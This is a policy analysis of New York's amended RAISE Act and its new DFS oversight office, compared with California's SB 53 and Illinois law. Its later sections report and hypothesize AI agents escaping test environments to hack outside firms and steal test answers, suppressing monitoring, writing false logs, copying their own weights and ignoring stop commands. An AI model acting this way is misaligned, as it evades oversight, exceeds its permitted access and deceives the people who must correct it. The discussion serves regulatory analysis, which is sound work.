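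The unit's other work could compete for its attention. It will also develop policy proposals and help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on the distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones. People who suffer these harms can complain to the attorney general, but outsiders may have no reason to complain about a missed incident report. EconoTimes reported on 18 November that the unit was still hiring, about six weeks before the reporting duty begins.

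## The oversight office in the Department of Financial Services

Under the bill passed in June 2025, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The agreement with Governor Hochul replaced both recipients with a single new office inside DFS. The office answers to the superintendent of financial services, who heads the department. The attorney general's new unit will depend on this office for much of its evidence.

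The amended act does not name the office. Hochul did so on 13 January 2026, a week after the chapter amendment appeared in the Assembly, when she proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, in her State of the State address. It would enforce "a suite of AI regulations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026), so the RAISE Act would be only part of its work. JD Supra's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* mentions laws on online safety, social media, algorithmic pricing, AI-generated performers and chatbots, and notes that the announcement gave no details of the office's structure or authority.

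The act's findings explain why the government should receive incident reports, but not why they should go to DFS, which regulates banks and insurers. According to JD Supra, Hochul's announcement called for a "central, authoritative body" for digital safety, which supports having a single office but doesn't explain placing it in DFS. DFS may have been chosen partly because it already charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervision, handles their confidential information, and runs an incident reporting system with a 72-hour deadline.

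On the day of the speech, the industry group Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed the proposal as a "forward-thinking move" that would give businesses a clear and consistent framework. Companies have something to gain from the change because they no longer have to send their incident reports directly to the official who can sue them.

### DFS's existing 72-hour rule

Section 500.17 of DFS's cybersecurity regulation (Title 23 of the state's Codes, Rules and Regulations) requires banks, insurers and other firms that DFS licenses to report serious cybersecurity incidents. The table compares this requirement with the reporting duty in the RAISE Act.

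| | DFS cybersecurity rule | RAISE Act, section 1422 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company reports | An incident that involves ransomware in a material part of its systems, is reasonably likely to do material harm to its operations, or affects it and must go to another authority | One of four kinds of critical safety incident |
| What starts the 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
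| Later information | The company must keep DFS up to date | The developer may file an amended report |
| What a company must do within 24 hours | Tell DFS about a ransom payment | Warn an authority of imminent danger to life |

The amended act does not mention the cybersecurity rule. The choice of DFS cannot explain why both have a 72-hour deadline, because the RAISE Act already had that limit in March 2025, when only the attorney general was to receive reports. MultiState compared the limit with data-breach deadlines in 2025, also before DFS had any part in the law.

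The amendments that brought in DFS also made "a determination" one of the events that start the reporting period, and DFS's cybersecurity rule uses nearly the same test. The drafters may have borrowed the wording from DFS, though the phrase is common enough that they could have come up with it themselves.

The two duties differ most for theft. An insurer must normally tell DFS within 72 hours of determining that its customer records have been stolen, even if no customer has lost money. A developer whose frontier model weights are stolen, including those of a model that can help design weapons, does not have to report the theft until someone dies or is injured as a result.

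### Registration and ownership

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. Section 1428, in the New York State Assembly's text, requires the developer to give its legal and trading names, its main address and New York offices, and three contacts for officials. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model gets a new owner or the information changes materially.

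A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50 percent. An investor with 8 percent of a private laboratory would appear in its statement, but the laboratory would not have to list that investor after going public. Federal securities law already requires large shareholders of public companies to disclose their holdings, which may be why the drafters required less of those companies.

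This is a registration system, not a licensing system. The office can prescribe the form and require information the act doesn't list, such as the number of frontier models a company has trained, but section 1428 does not let it reject a developer because it thinks the developer's models are unsafe.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. The act excludes only the contact details from publication, so the office could arguably publish the ownership information too. A list of names alone would be useful, because outsiders currently have to guess which companies meet the computing and revenue tests. Journalists could also use it to ask why a well-known developer hadn't filed.

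Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents but do not have to register, so they will not be on the list. The office may be unaware of some companies that must report to it.

A developer that fails to file a statement, or that does not correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The office can impose the fine itself, after notice and a hearing. A company that should have registered by 1 January 2027 but filed on 1 March would be 59 days late and could owe $59,000.

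Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) connects registration with fines of $1 million and $3 million, the maximums the attorney general can seek in court for the failures listed in section 1427. One of these is failing to "transmit" a document that the act requires. A disclosure statement probably qualifies, so a company that refused to register might face both this penalty and the daily fine. The daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a disclosure statement. The act does not define "large frontier model", but it presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

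### Who pays for the office

DFS will charge large frontier developers "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. The act does not specify what the shares are proportional to, though this will greatly affect how much the smaller companies on the list pay.

Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and four developers have registered, with yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion. If DFS divided the cost in proportion to revenue, they would pay $3 million, $1.5 million, $450,000 and $50,000. If it divided the cost equally, each would pay $1.25 million. For the smallest developer, that is 25 times its share based on revenue, and more than the maximum fine for a first failure to report an incident.

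Large frontier developers must pay the charge whether or not they are on the register. If a company pays late, the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean a penalty on top of the debt, which would double the bill, or only the debt itself, which would give a company little reason to pay on time.

Funding the office through charges on developers should spare it from competing with schools and hospitals for tax revenue, as small new agencies usually must. The act sets no cap on the charges, so the office can grow if its workload does. But the Legislature still has to appropriate the money before DFS can spend it, and the charges cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act. DIGIT's work on chatbots or algorithmic pricing will need other funds, and the act does not clearly let the state bill developers for the attorney general's lawsuits.

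The office depends on a handful of companies for its whole budget, which creates some risk that it will defer to them. That risk is smaller than it would be if the contributions were voluntary, because the developers cannot withhold the money or avoid the charge by choosing a different regulator.

### What only the attorney general can do

EconoTimes describes a split in which DIGIT handles registration and reporting while the attorney general sues. The table gives the division in more detail.

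| | DFS office | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports and internal-use summaries | Yes | Only if the office passes them on |
| Write rules under the act | Yes | No |
| Collect the developers' shares of the cost | Yes, through DFS | No |
| Penalize a failure to register | $1,000 a day, after a hearing | Probably, in court |
| Penalize a missed incident report | No | Yes, if the developer is large |
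| Penalize a false statement about catastrophic risk | No | Yes, if the developer is large |
| Penalize a breach of the developer's own safety plan | No | Yes |

The office can therefore fine a developer for giving the wrong address, but it cannot impose a fine for concealing an incident, even a catastrophic one. If it suspects concealment, it can seek a penalty only by referring the matter to the attorney general, who may decide not to sue.

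Central to DFS's other work is its power to send examiners into banks to inspect their books and question their staff. The RAISE Act gives the office no express right to enter a laboratory, interview engineers or demand internal records, which weakens the case for choosing a financial regulator. An official at DIGIT who doubts a report can ask the company's contact person for more information, but the act does not expressly oblige the company to answer.

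The attorney general has at least one source of information that does not pass through DFS. In September 2026, the attorney general's office publicized a portal for technology industry whistleblowers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An engineer could use it to report that an employer had concealed an incident.

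### Adding duties by rule

Section 1429 lets the office write rules to carry out the act. The office also "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples are information from after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and sending safety plans to the office. The act otherwise requires developers only to publish their safety plans.

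A developer could argue, though weakly, that permission to consider a requirement doesn't include permission to impose it. An agency doesn't need a statute to consider a requirement, and the words appear in a section titled "Rulemaking authority".

It is less clear how far the power extends. Suppose the office proposed that developers report every theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The rule would create a separate report without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, and it would restore part of what the 2026 amendments removed. Developers would object that the Legislature chose to require an injury and that an agency cannot reverse that choice. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's limits on indoor smoking, partly because the Legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree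 on limits itself. The office would have a better case than that agency did, since section 1429 expressly mentions additional reporting, but it could still lose. A rule requiring developers to explain how they had fixed the cause of a reported incident would be much less likely to be struck down, because the section specifically lists post-incident information.

At a news conference on 21 September 2026, Hochul said that the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. A bill in Congress from that summer would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Section 1429 does not seem to authorize such a requirement, because it would govern how a company builds and runs a model, not what the company discloses. The office could more plausibly require developers to report whether they have a kill switch.

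The office may also accept federal reporting in place of New York's. Under section 1422, it can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting duty and is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to rely on the federal standard declares this to the office and sends it a copy of each federal report when it files the report with the federal authorities. A federal rule with a 48-hour deadline for the same incidents could qualify, for example, but one with a 30-day deadline presumably would not.

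Because guidance documents can qualify, a standard that is voluntary at the federal level could become binding in New York. A developer that chose to follow designated guidance but failed to meet it would violate the RAISE Act. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops meeting the conditions.

### DIGIT by early December 2026

At the September news conference, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, who will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Gilman was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. The report does not name a director.

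EconoTimes reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, which gave large developers 52 days to register before the deadline of 1 January 2027. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a report by the local radio station WRFA, said developers would have to register "come November", but registration only opened that month.

By early December there was no news of a completed registration, a proposed rule or a charge to developers for the office's costs. A company can register without announcing it. The likely reason for the lack of rules is that sections 1428 and 1429 do not take effect until 1 January, with the rest of the new article. New York bills often let an agency adopt the necessary rules before a law takes effect, but the amended act has no such clause. State agencies must normally take public comments for at least 60 days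 before they adopt a rule. Unless DIGIT uses emergency procedures, any rule it proposes at the start of January is unlikely to be final before March.

For the first months, developers will have to work from the statute alone, with no official explanation of what "loss of control" means or which of the two triggers governs the 72-hour deadline. The office could publish informal guidance, which would not bind a court but would give careful companies something to follow. The power to collect money from developers also begins on 1 January, so the state presumably paid for the portal and Gilman's salary in 2026 from other funds.

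### Independence and expertise

New York's governor appoints the superintendent of financial services, with the Senate's consent, while voters elect the attorney general. Incident reports therefore no longer go to an elected official but to an office under the governor. If a future governor were trying to persuade a developer to build a large campus in the state, nothing in the act would protect DIGIT's staff from pressure to treat the developer's reports leniently. The attorney general has political interests too, but the June bill did not depend on one official's willingness to act.

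Expertise is the more immediate problem. A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that has to open a register and draft forms, but assessing incident reports takes different skills. If a developer reports that a model altered its own activity logs during a programming task, the office needs someone who can judge how serious this is by telling a software bug from deliberate deception and asking what else the model could reach on the company's network.

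DFS has some relevant experience. In September it advised banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models may warrant updating their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. That advice concerns how attackers might use a new model against a bank, so it does not require DFS to judge the quality of a developer's tests for dangerous biological knowledge.

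The state may be building that knowledge elsewhere. On the day the portal opened, Hochul said New York would open a center to test frontier AI systems independently, do research and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). She had first announced the center in January, with $30 million from the Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors. Chip Dispatch, apparently describing the same center, places it at the state university in Binghamton and reports $55 million in backing.

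Neither account connects the center to DIGIT, but the two could work together. The act lets the office share reports with "other governmental entities", and a center at a state university might count as one. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal models would be harder to share, because the office must try to restrict them to authorized people. It would have to clear the center's researchers individually and would want to check whether any of them also consulted for the companies concerned.

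### Sharing reports with other states

The power to share reports is also the basis for Narayan's proposal to use an existing platform for financial regulators as a confidential channel between states. Narayan is mainly concerned with risks that arise before a model reaches the public, when outsiders are least likely to notice them.

Suppose a developer tells DIGIT in 2027 that an unreleased model deceived its engineers and turned off part of their monitoring, and that copies of the model were running in data centers in Texas and Ohio. Officials in those states would learn of it only if DIGIT, the developer or the federal government told them. An existing secure channel would spare DIGIT from having to set one up during an emergency. It would also give an office in DFS a practical advantage that one in the homeland security division would probably not have had.

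The proposed platform would make sharing easier, but the office could still choose not to share. Each additional recipient would increase the risk that a description of an unrepaired weakness leaks. A state that learned of a dangerous model might have no legal power to act against it, although it could still warn hospitals or power companies to prepare.

The exchange would be one-sided at first, because few states require such reports. Chip Dispatch cites California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027. Even California would not fit easily into a financial regulators' platform, because developers there report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which would need access.

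## How closely the amended act follows California's SB 53

The amended RAISE Act takes its four categories of critical safety incident, and most of the definitions behind them, from California's SB 53, so developers must report the same events in both states. They will report to a financial regulator in New York and to an emergency office in California. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, so its first year gives some idea of how many reports New York can expect.

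### Where SB 53 came from

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. New York's bill used almost the same wording the following year, so the 72-hour deadline, on which the two states now differ, began in California.

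Newsom also convened a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June, five days after New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act. Under the report's approach, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies claim. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a narrower bill, to follow the group's recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

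An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to New York's June bill than the final law is. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described that version as sending incident reports to the attorney general and defining a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could also have updated the definition of a large developer by rule. The final text lowered the death threshold to more than 50, moved the reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and replaced the rulemaking power with yearly advice to the legislature. Both versions had the 15-day deadline.

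Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement, in which he presented the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

### What California requires after an incident

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a frontier developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES, but does not define "discovering". A company could argue that discovery requires confirmation by its investigators, while the state could argue that strong evidence is enough. New York's reference to a reasonable belief mostly resolves this ambiguity.

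SB 53's 24-hour warning of imminent danger works as New York's does. A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. As in New York, a smaller developer has the same duty to report but cannot be fined for failing to do so.

Unlike the amended act, SB 53 also protects employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these "covered employees" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's investigation.

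SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than those in New York's introduced bill, which extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. They could still help New York, because many of the people who would know about an incident at a Californian laboratory work in California. But missing New York's 72-hour deadline does not itself breach SB 53, so an employee who revealed only that might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

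### The first year

Cal OES has opened a portal through which developers and the public can file incident reports. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page that links to the portal, restates parts of the law but doesn't explain how the office interprets the four categories. No count of the reports received appears to be public. The first official numbers should come in the anonymized report that Cal OES must produce each year from 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must also advise the legislature by that date on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

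The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first prominent test of the reporting duty. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their view is understandable. The agents reached five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining category was deception, which requires a model to deceive its own developer. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had been wrong to veto the stricter bill.

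OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and a month later it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had opposed the law but now wanted it to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The request points to a weakness in SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which New York copied. The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model partway through its training, with fewer operations so far, is not yet a frontier model.

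OpenAI published its request on 21 August, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. No amendment to SB 53 appears to have become law in 2026.

The state's main response came under older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

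If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI could have had dozens of these incidents without owing the state any reports, because losing control of a model is reportable as such only if it causes death or bodily injury. Bonta's office seems to have learned the number by investigating. It announced its inquiry in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. This is closer to the deception category than the July hack, although an agent can disable a monitor without deceiving anyone. OpenAI may have reported it to Cal OES, but the public cannot tell.

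Neither Xinhua nor Boone mentions a claim under SB 53, and no fine under it has been reported. Bonta may have preferred the older laws for their remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine against the developer, whereas the suit asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits. The unfair competition penalties are small compared with SB 53's maximum fine, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one missed report. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted a violation for each person it found OpenAI had misled.

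The suit is a useful precedent for New York, whose attorney general may be able to seek similar orders under section 63(12) of the Executive Law. But the first year gives little reason to expect many incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and New York starts with the same four categories.

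### The two laws side by side

| Provision | SB 53 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | General-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of specified kinds | Same |
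| Critical safety incidents | Four categories | Same |
| Safety plan | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same ten, "in detail" |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, plus risk assessments from large developers | Same |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the office accepts |
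| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
| Warning of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Agency | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers register and pay the office's costs |
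| Rulemaking | Only to accept federal reporting standards | General, with power to consider further reporting duties |
| Employee protections | Yes | None |
| Territorial scope | No stated limit | Models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York |
| University research | No exemption | Exempt |
| Incidents involving smaller models | Law encourages reports | No provision |

The New York Legislature's findings also copy SB 53's sentence about prompt notice of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety." In SB 53, that sentence supports a 15-day reporting deadline.

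Some of the differences are smaller than they look. Gluck suggests in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the change from "approaches" to "handles" may have no practical effect, because both laws then list the same ten topics. That seems right for the verb alone, but her comparison leaves out the words "in detail". It also attributes to New York a "demonstrable evidence" test and a power to seek injunctions, which were in the passed bill but are not in the amended act.

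New York's act has a territorial limit that SB 53 lacks, which could matter for unreleased models. The limit makes no difference for a model on public sale, because customers in New York will use it. But if a developer trained a model in Texas and let only its staff in San Francisco use it, New York's act would probably not apply until someone used the model in New York, for instance at a branch office. California may therefore be entitled to hear about some of the most capable models before New York is.

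### One accident, two filings

Suppose a California company's frontier model operates the cranes at a port in Texas, and the company also sells access to the model in New York. On Monday 3 May 2027, the port's staff order the model to stop, but it keeps lifting and a falling load breaks a dockworker's leg. On Tuesday at 10 a.m., the port sends the developer logs showing that the model ignored three commands. The developer's engineers spend a week ruling out a faulty cable, and on Wednesday 12 May they confirm that the model was at fault.

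Both states require developers to report a loss of control that injures someone, even if it happens outside the state. New York's report is due on Friday 7 May at 10 a.m., because Tuesday's logs support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. California's is due on 19 May if the developer discovered the incident when it read the logs, or on 27 May if it discovered the incident only when it confirmed the cause.

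Both states require the same four items, so the developer could send the same description to each. It would still have to file twice, because neither law accepts a report made to another state. If it files both by New York's deadline, it is very unlikely to miss California's, because a company cannot discover an incident before it has grounds to believe one occurred.

However, the developer might prefer to wait. By 19 May it could tell California what caused the accident, while New York would have a 12-day-old report that mentioned a possible cable fault. New York's act would not require the developer to correct that report.

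DIGIT could ask California for its copy of the report, but California might not be able to share it. SB 53 lets officials pass reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own agencies. DIGIT has no such limit, so it could alert California on 7 May.

If the model were still ignoring commands at another port, the developer would also have 24 hours to warn an authority. One call to the port's police would probably satisfy both laws, because each requires notice to an authority suited to the incident, whether or not it is in the state that passed the law.

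If a large frontier developer reported the accident to neither state, it could owe $1 million in each.

### A single benchmark or two standards

Several law firms go further than Hochul's claim of a "unified benchmark" for the two states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and argues that they set a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes "essentially a national framework". But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws.

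Hochul's claim is mostly correct for the documents that companies publish. A developer can write one safety plan, and one report for each new model, for both states. A plan detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California. Both states use the same tests to decide who is a large developer.

The claim is much weaker for a company's dealings with the two governments. New York adds a register, a charge for the office's costs and a deadline too short for a full investigation, so a company that followed only SB 53 would break New York's law. A large developer that met all of New York's requirements could still break California's law by punishing an employee who had warned the attorney general.

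The two states' reporting requirements may also come to differ without any change to the statutes. DIGIT will apply the same wording as California, but it does not have to accept California's view that the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold. DIGIT can also write rules on further reporting, which Cal OES cannot do under SB 53. A rule making every theft of model weights reportable would create a larger difference than any in the table.

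### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, offers some evidence of which version other states will follow. The state Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 22 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the signing date as 7 July, but four other law firms give 6 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's.

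Illinois followed New York rather than California on deadlines and fines. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, an article on the bill as passed. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois also protects employees who raise safety concerns. In that respect it is closer to California.

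Illinois then went further than New York and California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. New York's bill would have required the same when it was introduced. The Illinois audits and the duty to have a safety plan both begin on 1 January 2028, so no one will know until after that date whether auditors find incidents that companies failed to report.

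DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws "very similar" apart from the audits. That fairly describes their structure, but California's 15-day deadline is now the exception among them. The states are converging on SB 53's structure while adding stricter terms, which supports Bores's remark that SB 53 was not the ceiling. Three laws are a small sample, though, and other states could still copy California's deadline.

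The approach has also gained some acceptance among past critics. The American Enterprise Institute opposed New York's June bill, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an "emerging consensus" on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety plans, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. It also notes that the federal government has actively opposed such state laws.

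## The same incidents under each version of the law

The passed bill, SB 53 and the amended act have overlapping wording, so their differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table applies each law to six incidents, five invented and one based on the AI agent break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The answers come from reading the New York State Senate's print B, AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Assembly's text of the amended act. They assume that the model ran at least partly in New York and, except in the last row, that the developer is large enough to be fined under all three laws.

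| | Passed bill | SB 53 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Large developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| To whom | Attorney general and homeland security division | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| How soon | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first missed report | $10 million | $1 million, large frontier developers only | $1 million, large frontier developers only |
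| **Stolen weights, nobody hurt** | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | No | No |
| **Agents leave a test and enter outside systems** | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| **Model deceives its developer in ordinary use, no harm yet** | Probably | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
| **Autonomous cyberattack, $1.2 billion in property loss** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
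| **AI-assisted chemical attack, 60 deaths** | Very probably | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Same as SB 53 |
| **Loss of control, one injury, developer with $200 million in revenue** | Uncertain | Yes, but no fine for silence | Yes, but no fine for silence |

### Stolen weights and no injury

The passed bill required a report if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53 and the amended act do not require a report until the theft leads to an injury, however dangerous the model is.

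The state might instead try the catastrophe category, since property includes intangible property and the weights of a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion. But a thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's copy in place. A catastrophic risk must also arise from an incident in which the model itself does something on the statute's list, such as carrying out a cyberattack, and a human break-in is not on the list.

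The answer could change if the model copied its own weights to an outside server. The list includes "evading the control of its frontier developer," although the loss would still have to exceed $1 billion. If the model misled its developer to escape, the deception category might apply even without a loss.

### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

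SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force at the time, and California officials said the OpenAI hack fell below its threshold. LawAI, a legal research institute, ruled out every category of incident under SB 53 except deception, and doubted that the hack fit that one.

The main obstacle is the requirement that the model deceive its own developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses unauthorized communication among the agents and tampering with infrastructure, but an agent can do both without misleading anyone.

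The state's best argument would rely on the agents' purpose, but it is difficult to describe what they did as subverting the developer's controls. Mission Local described the hack as an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, and an agent that hands in stolen answers deceives its developer about what it can do. However, stolen answers would make a model look better at hacking than it is, which would give the developer a reason to add safeguards.

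The answer is probably the same under New York's amended act. Under the passed bill, the developer would probably have had to report. The agents acted in ways that no user had requested, and the failure of a test environment looks like a critical failure of technical controls. The hack also showed that a model could, with nobody directing it, do something to a real company that would be a crime if a human did it.

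Under the passed bill, an incident had to provide evidence of an increased risk, but it did not have to cause the increase. A developer would therefore have a weak defense if it argued that the hack only revealed a risk that already existed. A better defense is that an unreleased model may never have run in New York.

A 72-hour deadline would not have made the state the first to learn of the intrusion. Hugging Face detected and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests, according to KQED. Under either version of the law, OpenAI's 72 hours would have started only when it had facts pointing to its own models. Under the amended act, Hugging Face could itself report the attack to DIGIT, as any member of the public can.

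### Deception in ordinary use

Suppose a developer uses its own model to maintain software on its network. The model turns off a monitoring tool that is slowing it down and writes in its activity log that the tool is still running. An engineer finds the false entry a week later, and nothing has been damaged.

SB 53 and the amended act require a report if the model's conduct demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". If the model had scored highly in hacking tests, its ability to hide from its developer would be alarming, and the developer should report it. If a model with modest abilities falsely claimed to have run a routine software check, that would also be deception, but it would be unlikely to demonstrate such a risk. Many episodes will fall between these two, so the table's answer is conditional.

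The passed bill would have covered more of these episodes. It did not require deception, so a model that openly turned off the monitoring tool could have triggered a report as a failure of controls. The increase in risk also did not have to be material.

Under all three laws, a developer can report only the deception it discovers, so the state will receive reports only about models whose deception was detected.

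### A cyberattack that destroys $1.2 billion in property

In the only incident that all three laws clearly cover, a model acting on its own attacks a group of companies and destroys data and equipment worth $1.2 billion. This is critical harm under the passed bill and a catastrophe under the other two laws, provided the attack counts as a single incident.

The answer is less certain if part of the loss is lost sales. Suppose the attack destroys $500 million of data and equipment and costs the victims $700 million in sales while their systems are down. The passed bill counted "damages to rights in money or property", which might include the lost sales. The amended act counts "damage to, or loss of, property", and lost sales are probably not property. On that reading, only the $500 million counts, and the developer would not have to report the attack as a catastrophe.

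Victims can also take months to add up their losses. If the known damage stood at $300 million on the third day, a developer could argue under SB 53 or the amended act that no critical safety incident had yet occurred. The passed bill would still have required a report by then, because an autonomous attack of that size is strong evidence that a larger one is possible.

### A chemical attack that kills 60 people

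A chemical attack that killed 60 people would pass the threshold in SB 53 and the amended act, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The passed bill required at least 100 deaths and serious injuries combined. The attack would probably meet that threshold too, because at least 40 other people would probably be badly hurt.

Even if it did not, the developer would very probably have had to report under the passed bill. Developers' terms of use generally forbid making weapons, so the attacker would have been using the model without authorization, and any safeguards the model had against such requests had failed. A model that has helped to kill 60 people is clearly able to help kill 100. The lower threshold in the amended act therefore makes it more certain that the developer must report, but it covers few attacks that the passed bill would have missed.

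The amended act is narrower in two respects. It requires the model to have provided "expert-level assistance", whereas the passed bill required only that the developer's model had "materially enabled" the harm. If the attacker was already a trained chemist and the model only saved him a few weeks of reading, the developer could argue that the model's help fell short of expert level. The amended act also has an exclusion for publicly accessible information, which might apply here.

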